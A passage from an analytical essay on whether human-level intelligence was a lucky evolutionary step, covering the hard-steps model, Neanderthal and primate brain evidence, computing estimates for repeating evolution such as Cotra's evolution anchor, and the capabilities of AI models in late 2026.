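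An earlier civilisation that died out without preventing our evolution would be a second example of human-level intelligence evolving. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, an industrial civilisation from the past 540 million years might have left no evidence that we could recognise. This is a reason to be cautious about calling humans unique, but nobody has any evidence that such a civilisation existed.

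### Neanderthals

Neanderthals come closest to a second example of human-level intelligence. Their braincases averaged 1,426 millilitres and ours average 1,478, according to the fossil measurements used in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019). The earlier hominin *Homo erectus* averaged 969, and the much older *Australopithecus afarensis* averaged 458. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among the hominins, or even among primates generally, and that our species then drove the others to extinction.

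Neanderthals support this idea only if humans caused their extinction, which is disputed. In Nautilus' *We Got Lucky as a Species* (2026), the neurogeneticist Kenneth Kosik describes visiting Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar, one of the Neanderthals' last refuges. The palaeoanthropologist who showed him round thought the last small groups there had probably died in a severe drought about 25,000 years ago. Humans had a more varied diet and occupied more of the peninsula. Competition with them may still have helped confine Neanderthals to a few refuges, even if drought killed the last groups.

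Neanderthals count as a second case of human-level intelligence only if they became intelligent separately from us. Miller and colleagues modelled how brain size changed with body size across the primate family tree and found two clear shifts among hominins, one when hominins split from other primates and another when the shared lineage of humans and Neanderthals split from the remaining hominins. A change that humans and Neanderthals both inherited counts only once. However, *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* says the two reached their large relative brain sizes by distinct evolutionary paths, so some of the growth may have happened separately in each.

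Humans and Neanderthals shared an ancestor within roughly the last million years, and that ancestor already had a brain far larger than a chimpanzee's. If brain size then increased separately in both lineages, Neanderthals are evidence that this final increase was not a fluke, but they aren't evidence of how likely an ape lineage was to begin evolving a larger brain.

### Whether humans have any new abilities

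If the last step required extraordinary luck, we might expect humans to have some ability with no forerunner in other animals. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study of intelligence that looked for such abilities and found none. Tool use, problem solving, following another animal's gaze and passing learned behaviour down the generations all occur in other species. Humans use these abilities to a much higher degree, but Mills and colleagues see a continuum between humans and other animals.

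This makes it less likely that humans acquired an entirely new faculty, but a forerunner can be very far from the finished ability. For example, monkeys that hear the alarm call for a particular predator make the right escape. We could call this a precursor of language, but we still wouldn't know how many lucky changes separate it from language.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, make a more basic objection to such comparisons. Researchers took the list of abilities from human psychology, so they end up measuring other animals as lesser versions of us. Complicated behaviour can also come from a simple mechanism, so some apparent precursors may not be precursors. Barton and Barrett also see no reason to assume that humans are unusual because they have more of whatever distinguishes other animals from one another. If they are right,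 we have to look at the brain itself.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Suzana Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) makes the best-known case that the human brain is ordinary except in its number of neurons. Her laboratory developed a way to count brain cells by breaking tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, and applied it to more than 30 species of mammals. The counts showed that the relationship between brain weight and number of neurons differs between groups of mammals. In rodents, ten times as many neurons make a brain about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons get bigger, while in primates they make it only 10 or 11 times as heavy. A hundredfold increase in neurons would therefore make a rodent brain more than 1,200 times as heavy, but a primate brain only 100 to 120 times as heavy.

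This would explain why brain weight is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain and a chimpanzee's both weigh about 400 grams. An African elephant's brain is three times as heavy as ours and has 257 billion neurons to our 86 billion. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports that 251 billion of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which leaves about 6 billion for everything else. The human cerebral cortex alone has about 16 billion, twice as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, according to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*.

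On this view, our ancestors needed more neurons, but not a new kind of brain. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* supports this. The human cortex has the same layers as that of other great apes and a similar mix of cell types. Its extra 8 billion or so neurons average out to almost 3 million more per hour over the period before birth when the brain produces them. Humans probably make these extra neurons by starting with more of the dividing cells that produce them and by continuing production for longer. Both sound like adjustments to an existing process, which natural selection could make in small steps.

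Some of the neuron counts are uncertain. Goriely (2024) reanalysed the human counts in *Eighty-six billion and counting* and concluded that the total could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Estimates for whales vary even more. Herculano-Houzel's method led to a prediction of about 3 billion cortical neurons in the pilot whale, but researchers using another method have reported more than 37 billion, over twice the human number. If the higher figure is right, an animal can have far more cortical neurons than we do without reaching human-level intelligence.

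Critics also doubt that neuron counts explain intelligence as well as this account requires. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes the evidence as ambiguous even among primates. Studies within single species are no clearer. Guppies bred for bigger brains performed better, but researchers found no effect of neuron number in laboratory mice, and the effect in humans seems moderate.

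Others argue that humans are not simply large primates. An earlier analysis had found the human brain to be only 10 percent heavier than expected for a primate of our size. Miller and colleagues object that it ignored how closely the species are related and included humans in the data used to set the expectation. Including humans makes any human exception look smaller. In their own analysis, hominin brains grew exceptionally relative to bodies, but the human neocortex is not exceptionally large compared with the rest of the brain.

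The front of the cortex may be an exception. *The prefrontal cortex* reports that this region, which is important for planning, covers up to 29 percent of the cortical surface in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 11.5 percent in rhesus monkeys, though it holds only about 8 percent of human cortical neurons. The shape of neurons may also matter. *Of mice and men* finds that human neural networks differ from those of mice in the branches on which neurons receive signals, but we can't tell from a comparison with mice whether that difference arose before or after our ancestors split from the other apes.

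I would be surprised by none of these exceptions if evolution had simply enlarged an ape's brain and adjusted it along the way.

The main gap in the case is that nobody can infer a brain's wiring from its cell count, so an improbable change in how the cortex learns could have occurred without affecting any of these numbers. Luck could also have played a part earlier. Among the mammals in Herculano-Houzel's chapter, only primates pack neurons into the cortex so densely. If that arrangement was a fluke, the human brain could have grown easily from a very rare starting point. But birds also pack their neurons densely, which makes such a fluke less likely.

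If the step from clever animals to humans was mostly a matter of brain size, it could also be quick for machines. Shulman suggests that human-level AI might arrive with little warning after AI reaches the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee.

### Genes, selection and a near extinction

According to *Molecular evolutionary analysis of human primary microcephaly genes*, brains grew over 4 to 5 million years from about 450 grams in australopithecines, early hominins with brains little larger than a chimpanzee's, to about 1,400 grams in modern humans. One unconfirmed hypothesis about the genetic cause concerns DUF1220, a protein segment that the genome encodes many times. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* argues that extra copies increased the number of neurons in monkeys and apes, and most of all in humans. Genomes often gain copies of a sequence by accident, so if each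 copy added some neurons, evolution could have enlarged the brain in small steps.

Microcephaly genes are another natural place to look, because mutations in them leave people with unusually small brains. The evidence from these genes is harder to interpret. In one of the study's comparisons, selection on the branch that includes humans seemed to differ from selection on other mammals (p = 0.03), but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

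Biologists also disagree about why hominin brains grew. Miller and colleagues found that they grew in a consistent direction and at an increasing rate, as they would if larger brains created conditions that favoured still larger ones. Hubbe and Harvati's study of fossil skulls, reported in Nield's *The Evolution of The Human Skull May Have Been Very Different* (2026), suggests that steady selection for bigger brains may have played little part. If so, another clever ape in the same conditions might not have evolved such a large brain.

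Kosik makes a different case for luck. In 2023, researchers in Shanghai used the genomes of living people to estimate the size of past populations. They inferred that about 900,000 years ago, as the ice ages became more severe, our ancestors fell to around 1,280 breeding individuals and stayed near that number for 117,000 years. Up to 99 percent of the population may have died. Kosik puts the minimum for long-term survival at between 500 and 5,000, so our ancestors could easily have died out.

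The selection effect applies fully here, because we would find that our ancestors had survived however unlikely their survival was. But even if the odds against them were a hundred to one, intelligence would be only a hundred times rarer, a tiny factor compared with the 1 in 10^1000 of Hard Intelligence. Human-level intelligence might also still have evolved if they had died out, because *Homo erectus*, with a brain of about 1,000 millilitres, had already reached Asia. The inference depends on a model of modern genomes, and there are almost no fossils from the period to check it against.

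A small population could also have mattered because chance can spread a genetic variant through a thousand individuals far more easily than through a million. Kosik thinks the survivors' genes set the course for the modern brain. If one of those variants was essential to the modern brain but useless at first, the bottleneck would have been a lucky event in the brain's evolution. However, nobody has identified such a variant, and the brain had nearly doubled in size before the bottleneck began.

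### How long the last step took

Since the number of intelligent species is such a poor guide, we have to rely more on timing. Under the hard-steps model, a hard step that finishes at all is equally likely to finish at any point in the window left to it. Suppose everything else that human-level intelligence needed was ready A million years ago, and the Earth has 1,100 million habitable years left. The chance that a single remaining hard step finishes as early as ours did is then

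A/(A + 1,100)

If the prerequisites were ready 10 million years ago, this is 10/1,110, or about 1 percent, however hard the step is.

A low probability counts against the hard step only if some alternative makes the observed timing more likely. The natural alternative is an easy step that usually takes about A million years. The table shows the chance that each step finishes at about the moment ours did. The chance is slightly higher for the easy step because we chose its usual duration to match the facts.

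| When everything else was ready | Chance that a hard step finishes this early | Odds for the easy step against the hard one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million years ago (split from chimpanzees) | 0.5% | 68 to 1 |
| 10 million | 0.9% | 41 to 1 |
| 20 million (dolphins already had large brains) | 1.8% | 21 to 1 |
| 70 million (around the first primates) | 6% | 6 to 1 |
| 300 million (split from birds) | 21% | 1.7 to 1 |
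| 600 million (early nervous systems) | 35% | about even |

What the timing shows about the difficulty of the step depends on which prerequisites it had. If the step required hands, an ape's brain and a life on the ground, the prerequisites are recent and the step was probably not hard. If it required only a moderately clever animal that could handle objects, the prerequisites may be very old. Many lineages could then have met them for hundreds of millions of years without taking the step, and the date when it happened would not be evidence against its being hard.

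This also explains why people have drawn different conclusions from the same model. Shulman and Bostrom allow at most one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and Shulman thinks there was probably no more than one since the first primates. Some readers have gone further and concluded that even one hard step since the chimpanzee split is improbable. Shulman and Bostrom assume that our arrival completed a hard step, and their limit rules out a second one in the same short period. The first step had to finish in the last 6 million years, but the wait for it could have begun much earlier. The stronger conclusion follows only if the wait began at about the time of the split, as in the top row of the table.

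*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* reaches the stronger conclusion by comparing durations. Hard steps should take about as long, on average, as the Earth's remaining habitable time of hundreds of millions of years, and apes became humans much faster than that. This argument is good if an ape was the earliest animal that could have taken the step, but it fails if earlier animals could have taken the difficult part, because the few million years from ape to human would then be only the last part of the time the step took.

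The short time between ape and human doesn't rule out that the change was a hard step. Another version of the argument concludes that it does, because if hard steps were typically that short, there must have been around a hundred of them, which would conflict with the long habitable time still ahead. But the model predicts equal gaps only on average. With five hard steps in all, there is about a 1 percent chance that the last gap is 10 million years or less. That is unlikely, but five steps with one short gap still fit our dates more than a million times better than a hundred steps do. Someone who was certain that the change was hard should therefore conclude that the last gap was short by chance, not that there were a hundred steps.

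The earlier table of credences gave 18 percent to luck on the last stretch, after convergence had ruled out the middle stretch. Suppose all of that 18 percent was for a single hard step. If we were certain that the step's prerequisites were ready only 10 million years ago, the timing would cut the 18 percent to less than 1 percent and raise Non-hard Intelligence from 59 to about 71 percent. If we thought the prerequisites were equally likely to be that recent or as old as nervous systems, the last stretch would fall only to about 10 percent, and Non-hard Intelligence would rise to about 64 percent. Any credence in one-time luck, such as surviving a bottleneck, would not change.

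## From evolution's difficulty to the engineer's: computing estimates and the AI built so far

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, an engineer still has to build an intelligent machine, either by repeating evolution on a computer or by finding a quicker method. Several researchers have estimated how much computing power repeating evolution would take, and the AI systems of 2026 give some evidence about quicker methods.

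### The cost of repeating evolution in a year

The estimates use two similarly named units. FLOP measures the total number of arithmetic operations, and FLOPS measures the number per second. A year has about 30 million seconds, so confusing a yearly total with a rate makes an estimate wrong by a factor of about 30 million.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to run to repeat the relevant evolution in one year. They left out organisms without nervous systems, which removes most of evolution's trials. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects. They then counted neurons instead of animals, because most of the computation in an evolutionary algorithm usually goes to scoring the candidates, and scoring a brain plausibly means running it while it develops, learns and behaves.

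If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. This estimate is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied it by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would mean running all of these neurons a billion times faster than real time. The remaining input is the computation needed to simulate one neuron, which depends on how detailed the simulation is.

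| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed to repeat a billion years in one |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin-Huxley) model | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Detailed model that divides the neuron into compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

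Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. It would require a computer to simulate each neuron with about one arithmetic operation every 15 minutes.

The slip matters for their forecast that even a century of progress at the pace of the time would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer then, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that pace brings 15 tenfold improvements, just enough to reach the printed figure of 10^31. Reaching the corrected figure of 10^34 would take about 120 years, which supports their conclusion better.

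They also expected bigger or more specialised machines to add only a few more factors of ten, and so far that looks about right. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, describes a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so the site could reach about 7 × 10^20 FLOPS. That is between two and three factors of ten above the 2012 trend, though the K computer's operations were more precise. SpaceX has since built a larger site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI lists in *Our latest work* as the world's largest AI data centre. The lowest entry in the table is still about 13 factors of ten above the New Carlisle site.

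### What an engineer could leave out

Natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it cannot use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Much selection is driven by contests unrelated to intelligence, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also gets stuck on designs that no small change can improve. A programmer could notice this and relax the selection for a while, or give the candidates a graded series of intelligence tests so that the next step is always within reach. The programmer may also be able to evaluate a candidate without simulating every neuron for its whole life.

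Shulman and Bostrom think savings like these could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they could not find a basis for saying how many. They wrote that, for all anyone knew, it might be 5, 10 or 25.

If the savings are 5 orders of magnitude, a year of computing at the New Carlisle data centre would fall short of repeating evolution by a factor of about 140 million, even with the neuron model that needs the least computation. If they are 10, it would fall short by about 1,400. If they are 25, the data centre could repeat evolution with the most detailed neurons in the table and have capacity to spare. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends almost entirely on a quantity that nobody knows how to estimate, so Shulman and Bostrom turned instead to the argument from problem difficulty.

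### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation for a forecast of when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes it in full. It has three steps:

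1. Neurons have existed for something like 600 million years, which Cotra rounds to 10^16 seconds.
2. About 10^21 nematode worms are alive at any time, and each performs about 10,000 FLOPS, for a combined rate of 10^25 FLOPS.
3. Multiplying the two gives a total of 10^41 FLOP.

Worms represent all animals here because small animals are so numerous. Cotra estimates that today's 7 billion people perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOPS, roughly as much as the worms. For most of the past, though, there were far fewer people and probably just as many worms.

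Cotra's result is a total, so to compare it with Shulman and Bostrom's rates, we have to multiply those rates by the length of the run. A year at 10^34 to 10^44 FLOPS comes to between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The lower end is three times Cotra's figure, although Shulman and Bostrom's estimate starts from insects and Cotra's from worms. The two are close partly because both assume that simulating a neuron takes very little computation. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to about 33 FLOPS per neuron. Using the electrically realistic model for the same worms would raise the total to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP.

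Cotra called this the evolution anchor. It was the most demanding of the forecast's six biological comparisons, and Cotra gave it a weight of 10 percent. The reasoning is that human designs and training methods should be about as efficient as natural selection, so the computation that evolution needed is a soft upper limit on what engineers will need. The forecast became influential. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a survey in which the forecast was the second most common source that people deferred to about when such AI would arrive.

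Ahuja and Schmidt also collected criticisms of the anchor, and some critics replace its calculation altogether. The forecaster Ege Erdil started from energy. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year and radiates about as much back into space. Landauer's limit is the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At the temperature of space, the Earth's yearly energy would be enough for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then made rough reductions to this figure because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer than space, an arithmetic operation takes hundreds of erasures, real systems use far more than the minimum energy, and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

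Ahuja and Schmidt thought this method better grounded, because scientists know the Earth's energy budget fairly well. But living things compute much less efficiently than Landauer's limit allows. When Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that limit with the rate at which a human brain turns energy into computation, the total fell to 6 × 10^40 FLOP. With the rate for a whole human body, it fell to 2 × 10^40. They present both totals as upper limits, yet both are slightly below the figure Cotra got by counting worms, so the two methods can't both be right. Still, a gap of two to five times is small by the standards of these estimates.

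Other critics doubt that any such total is informative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues that progress depends on new paradigms and recommends ignoring biological anchors. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's view with a Victorian scientist who tries to predict space travel by extrapolating the size of ships until one is as big as the Moon. Shulman replied that better methods have mostly followed soon after researchers got more computing power, which would make computation reasonable to track. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, thinks the evolution anchor deserves only 3 percent of the weight because evolution is such an inefficient algorithm.

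Jennifer Lin, however, pointed out that evolution searched over ways of building a brain, including how its parts connect and how the connections change during life. Lin thinks this space is much larger than the range of designs AI researchers were using in 2020, and that nobody knows how to describe it. If the human brain lies outside the range engineers search, even a search using 10^41 FLOP might not find anything like it.

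### The cost of a world for the brains

Cotra's total covers only brains. Sempere objects that a simulated brain also needs an environment to sense and act on. To train AlphaGo, the program with which the AI company DeepMind beat the best human Go players, a computer had to keep track of the board as well as run the player. Rerunning evolution would require simulating a whole world, and Sempere doesn't know how detailed it would have to be.

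The addition seems trivial at first. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running it for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Simulating the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are at most a few trillionths of 10^41 FLOP.

But a single game of Minecraft can't hold 10^21 worms. Suppose instead that we give the simulated world as much computing power as all the brains in it, which would only double the total. Spreading those 10^25 FLOPS over the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres gives a plot ten metres on a side 2 × 10^12 FLOPS. That could run four copies of Minecraft, which might well be enough for a crow or an ape. But dividing the 10^25 FLOPS among the worms gives each only 10,000. Giving every worm its own Minecraft would raise the total to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. So the size of the correction depends on whether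 the early, tiny animals needed rich surroundings for their descendants to become intelligent, and nobody knows whether they did. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence, but gave up.

Some people think the simulated world would have to be far more exact. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose argued that evolution acts on whole organisms, down to their DNA, and estimated that simulating them atom by atom would take 10^60 FLOP, even at one operation per atom per second. Shulman and Bostrom think such pessimism is probably not well founded. Copying nature closely may be a poor way to breed the intelligence an engineer wants, because natural selection favors fast reflexes and sharp eyesight, while an artificial world could reward abstract reasoning. They also considered putting the simulated creatures into robot bodies, so that the physics would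 not need to be simulated. That fails because robots can't live faster than real time, and the important stages of evolution could take millions of years.

### If evolution was lucky

All these totals describe evolution on one planet where it succeeded. Erdil pointed out that if evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in N, an engineer might need enough computing power to simulate evolution on N planets, so the totals are not an upper limit.

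Erdil tried to estimate the correction. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he began with Hanson's model of civilisations that spread visibly through space. Its middle scenario assumes about six hard steps and puts one such civilisation on every 10^20 planets. Multiplying Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by 10^20 would give 10^61. But Erdil also drew on AI researcher John Schulman's remark that running N separate computations and keeping the best is much less useful than running one computation N times as long. He concluded that the correction was probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which puts the total between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

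In the hard-steps model, one long run is better than many short ones. If intelligence takes n hard steps, a planet's chance of completing them all grows with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, doubling the length of the run multiplies the chance by 64, while adding a second planet only doubles it. Turning one chance in N into a good chance therefore takes a run roughly N^(1/n) times as long.

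| Share of planets that succeed | 1 hard step | 2 hard steps | 3 hard steps | 6 hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 million times longer | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 10^20 | 10^10 | 5 million | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10^1000 | 10^1000 | 10^500 | 10^333 | 10^167 |

With one planet in 10^20 and three to six hard steps, the correction is between about three and seven orders of magnitude, close to Erdil's limit. If there was only one hard step, as in the first column, a long run has no advantage over many planets, and the correction is the full 20 orders of magnitude. The timing evidence suggested that only one or two hard steps came after the first nervous systems, so a long run could save little computing on the part of evolution that matters for AI.

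The limit of six also rests on the figure of 10^20. Nothing in the Earth's history rules out a much rarer event, because the date of a hard step is almost no evidence of how hard it was. In an infinite universe N could be arbitrarily large, so any correction that grows with N, however slowly, would have no upper limit. But Hanson's figure may exaggerate the problem, because it covers every obstacle between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space. An engineer can ignore the obstacles before nerve cells and after human-level intelligence.

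Erdil also thought that no correction would be needed if everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, too quickly for a hard step. Like the earlier arguments from the speed of human evolution, this one fails if the wait for a hard step started long before there were apes.

The neuron counts give a better reason for optimism. Luck on the last stretch multiplies only the computation needed for that stretch, which was comparatively little. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total, a ten-millionth of the number in all animals. At one FLOPS per neuron, the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees' come to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Repeating that stretch a million times would take 2 × 10^38 FLOP, which is still small compared with 10^41 FLOP. This assumes that the engineer already has something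 like an ape's brain running on a computer. And if any clever animal could have taken the last step, evolution's attempts at it involved many more brains than those of our ancestors.

### How the largest AI systems compare

Companies train a single large network on data, and nobody is trying to repeat evolution on this scale. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some 2026 models may have used more, but even a run a hundred times larger would narrow the very wide gap by only two orders of magnitude.

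| What the estimate counts | Total (FLOP) | Compared with training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, at the human body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^13 times |
| All neurons, based on worms (Cotra) | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 times |
| All neurons, based on insects (Shulman and Bostrom, recalculated) | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^24 times |
| Energy, starting from Landauer's limit (Erdil) | 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 times |
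| Cotra's total with the largest correction for luck (Erdil) | 10^47 | 2 × 10^20 times |
| Atoms in living things and their surroundings (Meandering Moose) | 10^60 | 2 × 10^33 times |

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years, but it can't continue that long on anything like present hardware. At the efficiency of the New Carlisle data centre, which draws about 1.1 gigawatts, 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 40,000 years. Engineers who wanted to repeat evolution would need far more efficient machines, or most of the reductions in computation that Shulman and Bostrom hoped for.

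The computation used to train AI is much closer to that of a human lifetime than to that of evolution. Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second for one brain implies about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years, so training Grok 4 took about 500 lifetimes' worth. That is still a tiny fraction of the computation all animals performed during the evolution of humans.

A model's capability depends on more than computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that observers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some suspect it lacked improvements in training methods that other companies had found. If designers can find ways to get the same ability from less computation, estimates of the computation evolution used are a poor guide to how much AI will need, and probably overstate it.

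### What AI could do by late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest public models at the end of 2026. In one experiment, an Anthropic engineer asked it to design an operating system. Starting from an empty folder, it coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with its own drivers, windows and login screen, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes the model working out how to control a small keyboard that apparently came with no public instructions, then writing six games for it at the first attempt.

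Mollick says this is "almost" artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer. That standard is easier to meet than matching humans in virtually all domains of interest, because it leaves out physical work and dealing with people.

Tests on real work suggest the same thing. Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a person's. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the two best models averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why ordinary benchmarks make AI look more capable than this, including that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers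 sometimes train models for the test.

A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index fell short. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they had trouble telling which findings mattered. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

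AI is even weaker at controlling a body. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November test in which nine models each wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse perfectly. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could also play a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes. The main difficulty was closing the robot's fingers around an object.

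So AI has not reached human level in the sense that the evolutionary argument requires, but the remaining gaps are shrinking. When a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand his own job over to AI models in February 2026, they failed every task he set. In the later test, models completed most of a demanding checklist. The tasks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone.

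### Whether built AI counts as a second origin

Capable AI, like sonar, is ordinary evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort, because we could easily have lived in a world where computers never got beyond arithmetic.

AI doesn't belong on the list of independent lineages with the octopus, because a language model learns from the writing of people who were already intelligent. Its designers were also human, and they took the idea of a network of neurons from brains. The octopus inherited only nerve cells and some old genes from an ancestor it shares with us. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared today's models to ghosts rather than animals, because they come from imitating human text and not from evolution. He described training on internet text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution.

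A substitute of this kind could succeed even if evolution had needed extraordinary luck. Suppose you think there is a chance c that training on human text would have produced today's abilities even if workable algorithms for intelligence were as rare as Hard Intelligence requires. Then the success of AI favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of at most 1/c, which is 2 if c is one half.

In the earlier table of credences, Non-hard Intelligence stood at about 64 percent after we accounted for convergence and read the timing cautiously. AI is evidence about brains, not about the origin of cells, so a factor of 2 would halve only the entries for nervous systems and the last stretch. That would raise Non-hard Intelligence to about 70 percent. Nearly three quarters of the remaining doubt would be about luck before nerve cells evolved, which a programmer can mostly ignore.

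Systems that learn without human examples are better evidence, because c is lower for them. The first AlphaGo trained on games between human experts before it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone and became stronger than the original. It shows that a simple learning method can go from random moves to superhuman play in small steps, the sort of smooth path that Non-hard Intelligence predicts. But Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a world that takes almost no computation to simulate, and a program that plays it perfectly can't do anything else. The leading general models still begin with human text. A machine that became broadly intelligent in a simulated world, with no human examples, would come much closer to a second origin, though people would still have designed its learning method and its world.

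### Whether easy for evolution means feasible for engineers

The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that if evolution could produce intelligence without great luck, engineers will not find it extremely difficult to produce. The record of AI so far supports the claim about engineers more than it supports inferring that claim from evolution.

Different abilities are evidently hard for evolution and for engineers. Many animals can pick up an awkward object and only one living species writes computer programs, yet the models of 2026 write programs well and can barely load a dishwasher. Moravec noticed this reversal decades ago and attributed it to evolution having spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement and very little time on abstract reasoning. If he was right, the time evolution spent on an ability is some evidence of how much work went into it, but an ability's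 rarity is little evidence of whether engineers can build it.

This weakens any step-by-step comparison in which an ability that evolved many times should come early for machines and one that evolved once should come late. It doesn't refute the premise, which says only that the task should not be *extremely* difficult, and robots are improving. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Laurente-Ticong reports, better control software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from 5 attempts in 10 to all 10, with no change to the model.

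The success of AI also can't prove that intelligence was easy to evolve. Even if AI passed every human test, someone could remain certain of Hard Intelligence without contradiction. They would just have to conclude that engineers used foresight, or human text, to produce what evolution produced by luck.

Machines now provide more direct evidence than the fossil record about whether engineers can build human-level AI. Similarly, Ahuja and Schmidt judged in 2023 that biological anchors had already become less informative because forecasters could extrapolate from AI itself. Evolution still provides some evidence about the abilities that machines lack. Crows and octopuses, for instance, have small brains and no human text to learn from, yet they learn to handle unfamiliar objects, so whatever robots lack for this does not require a human brain.
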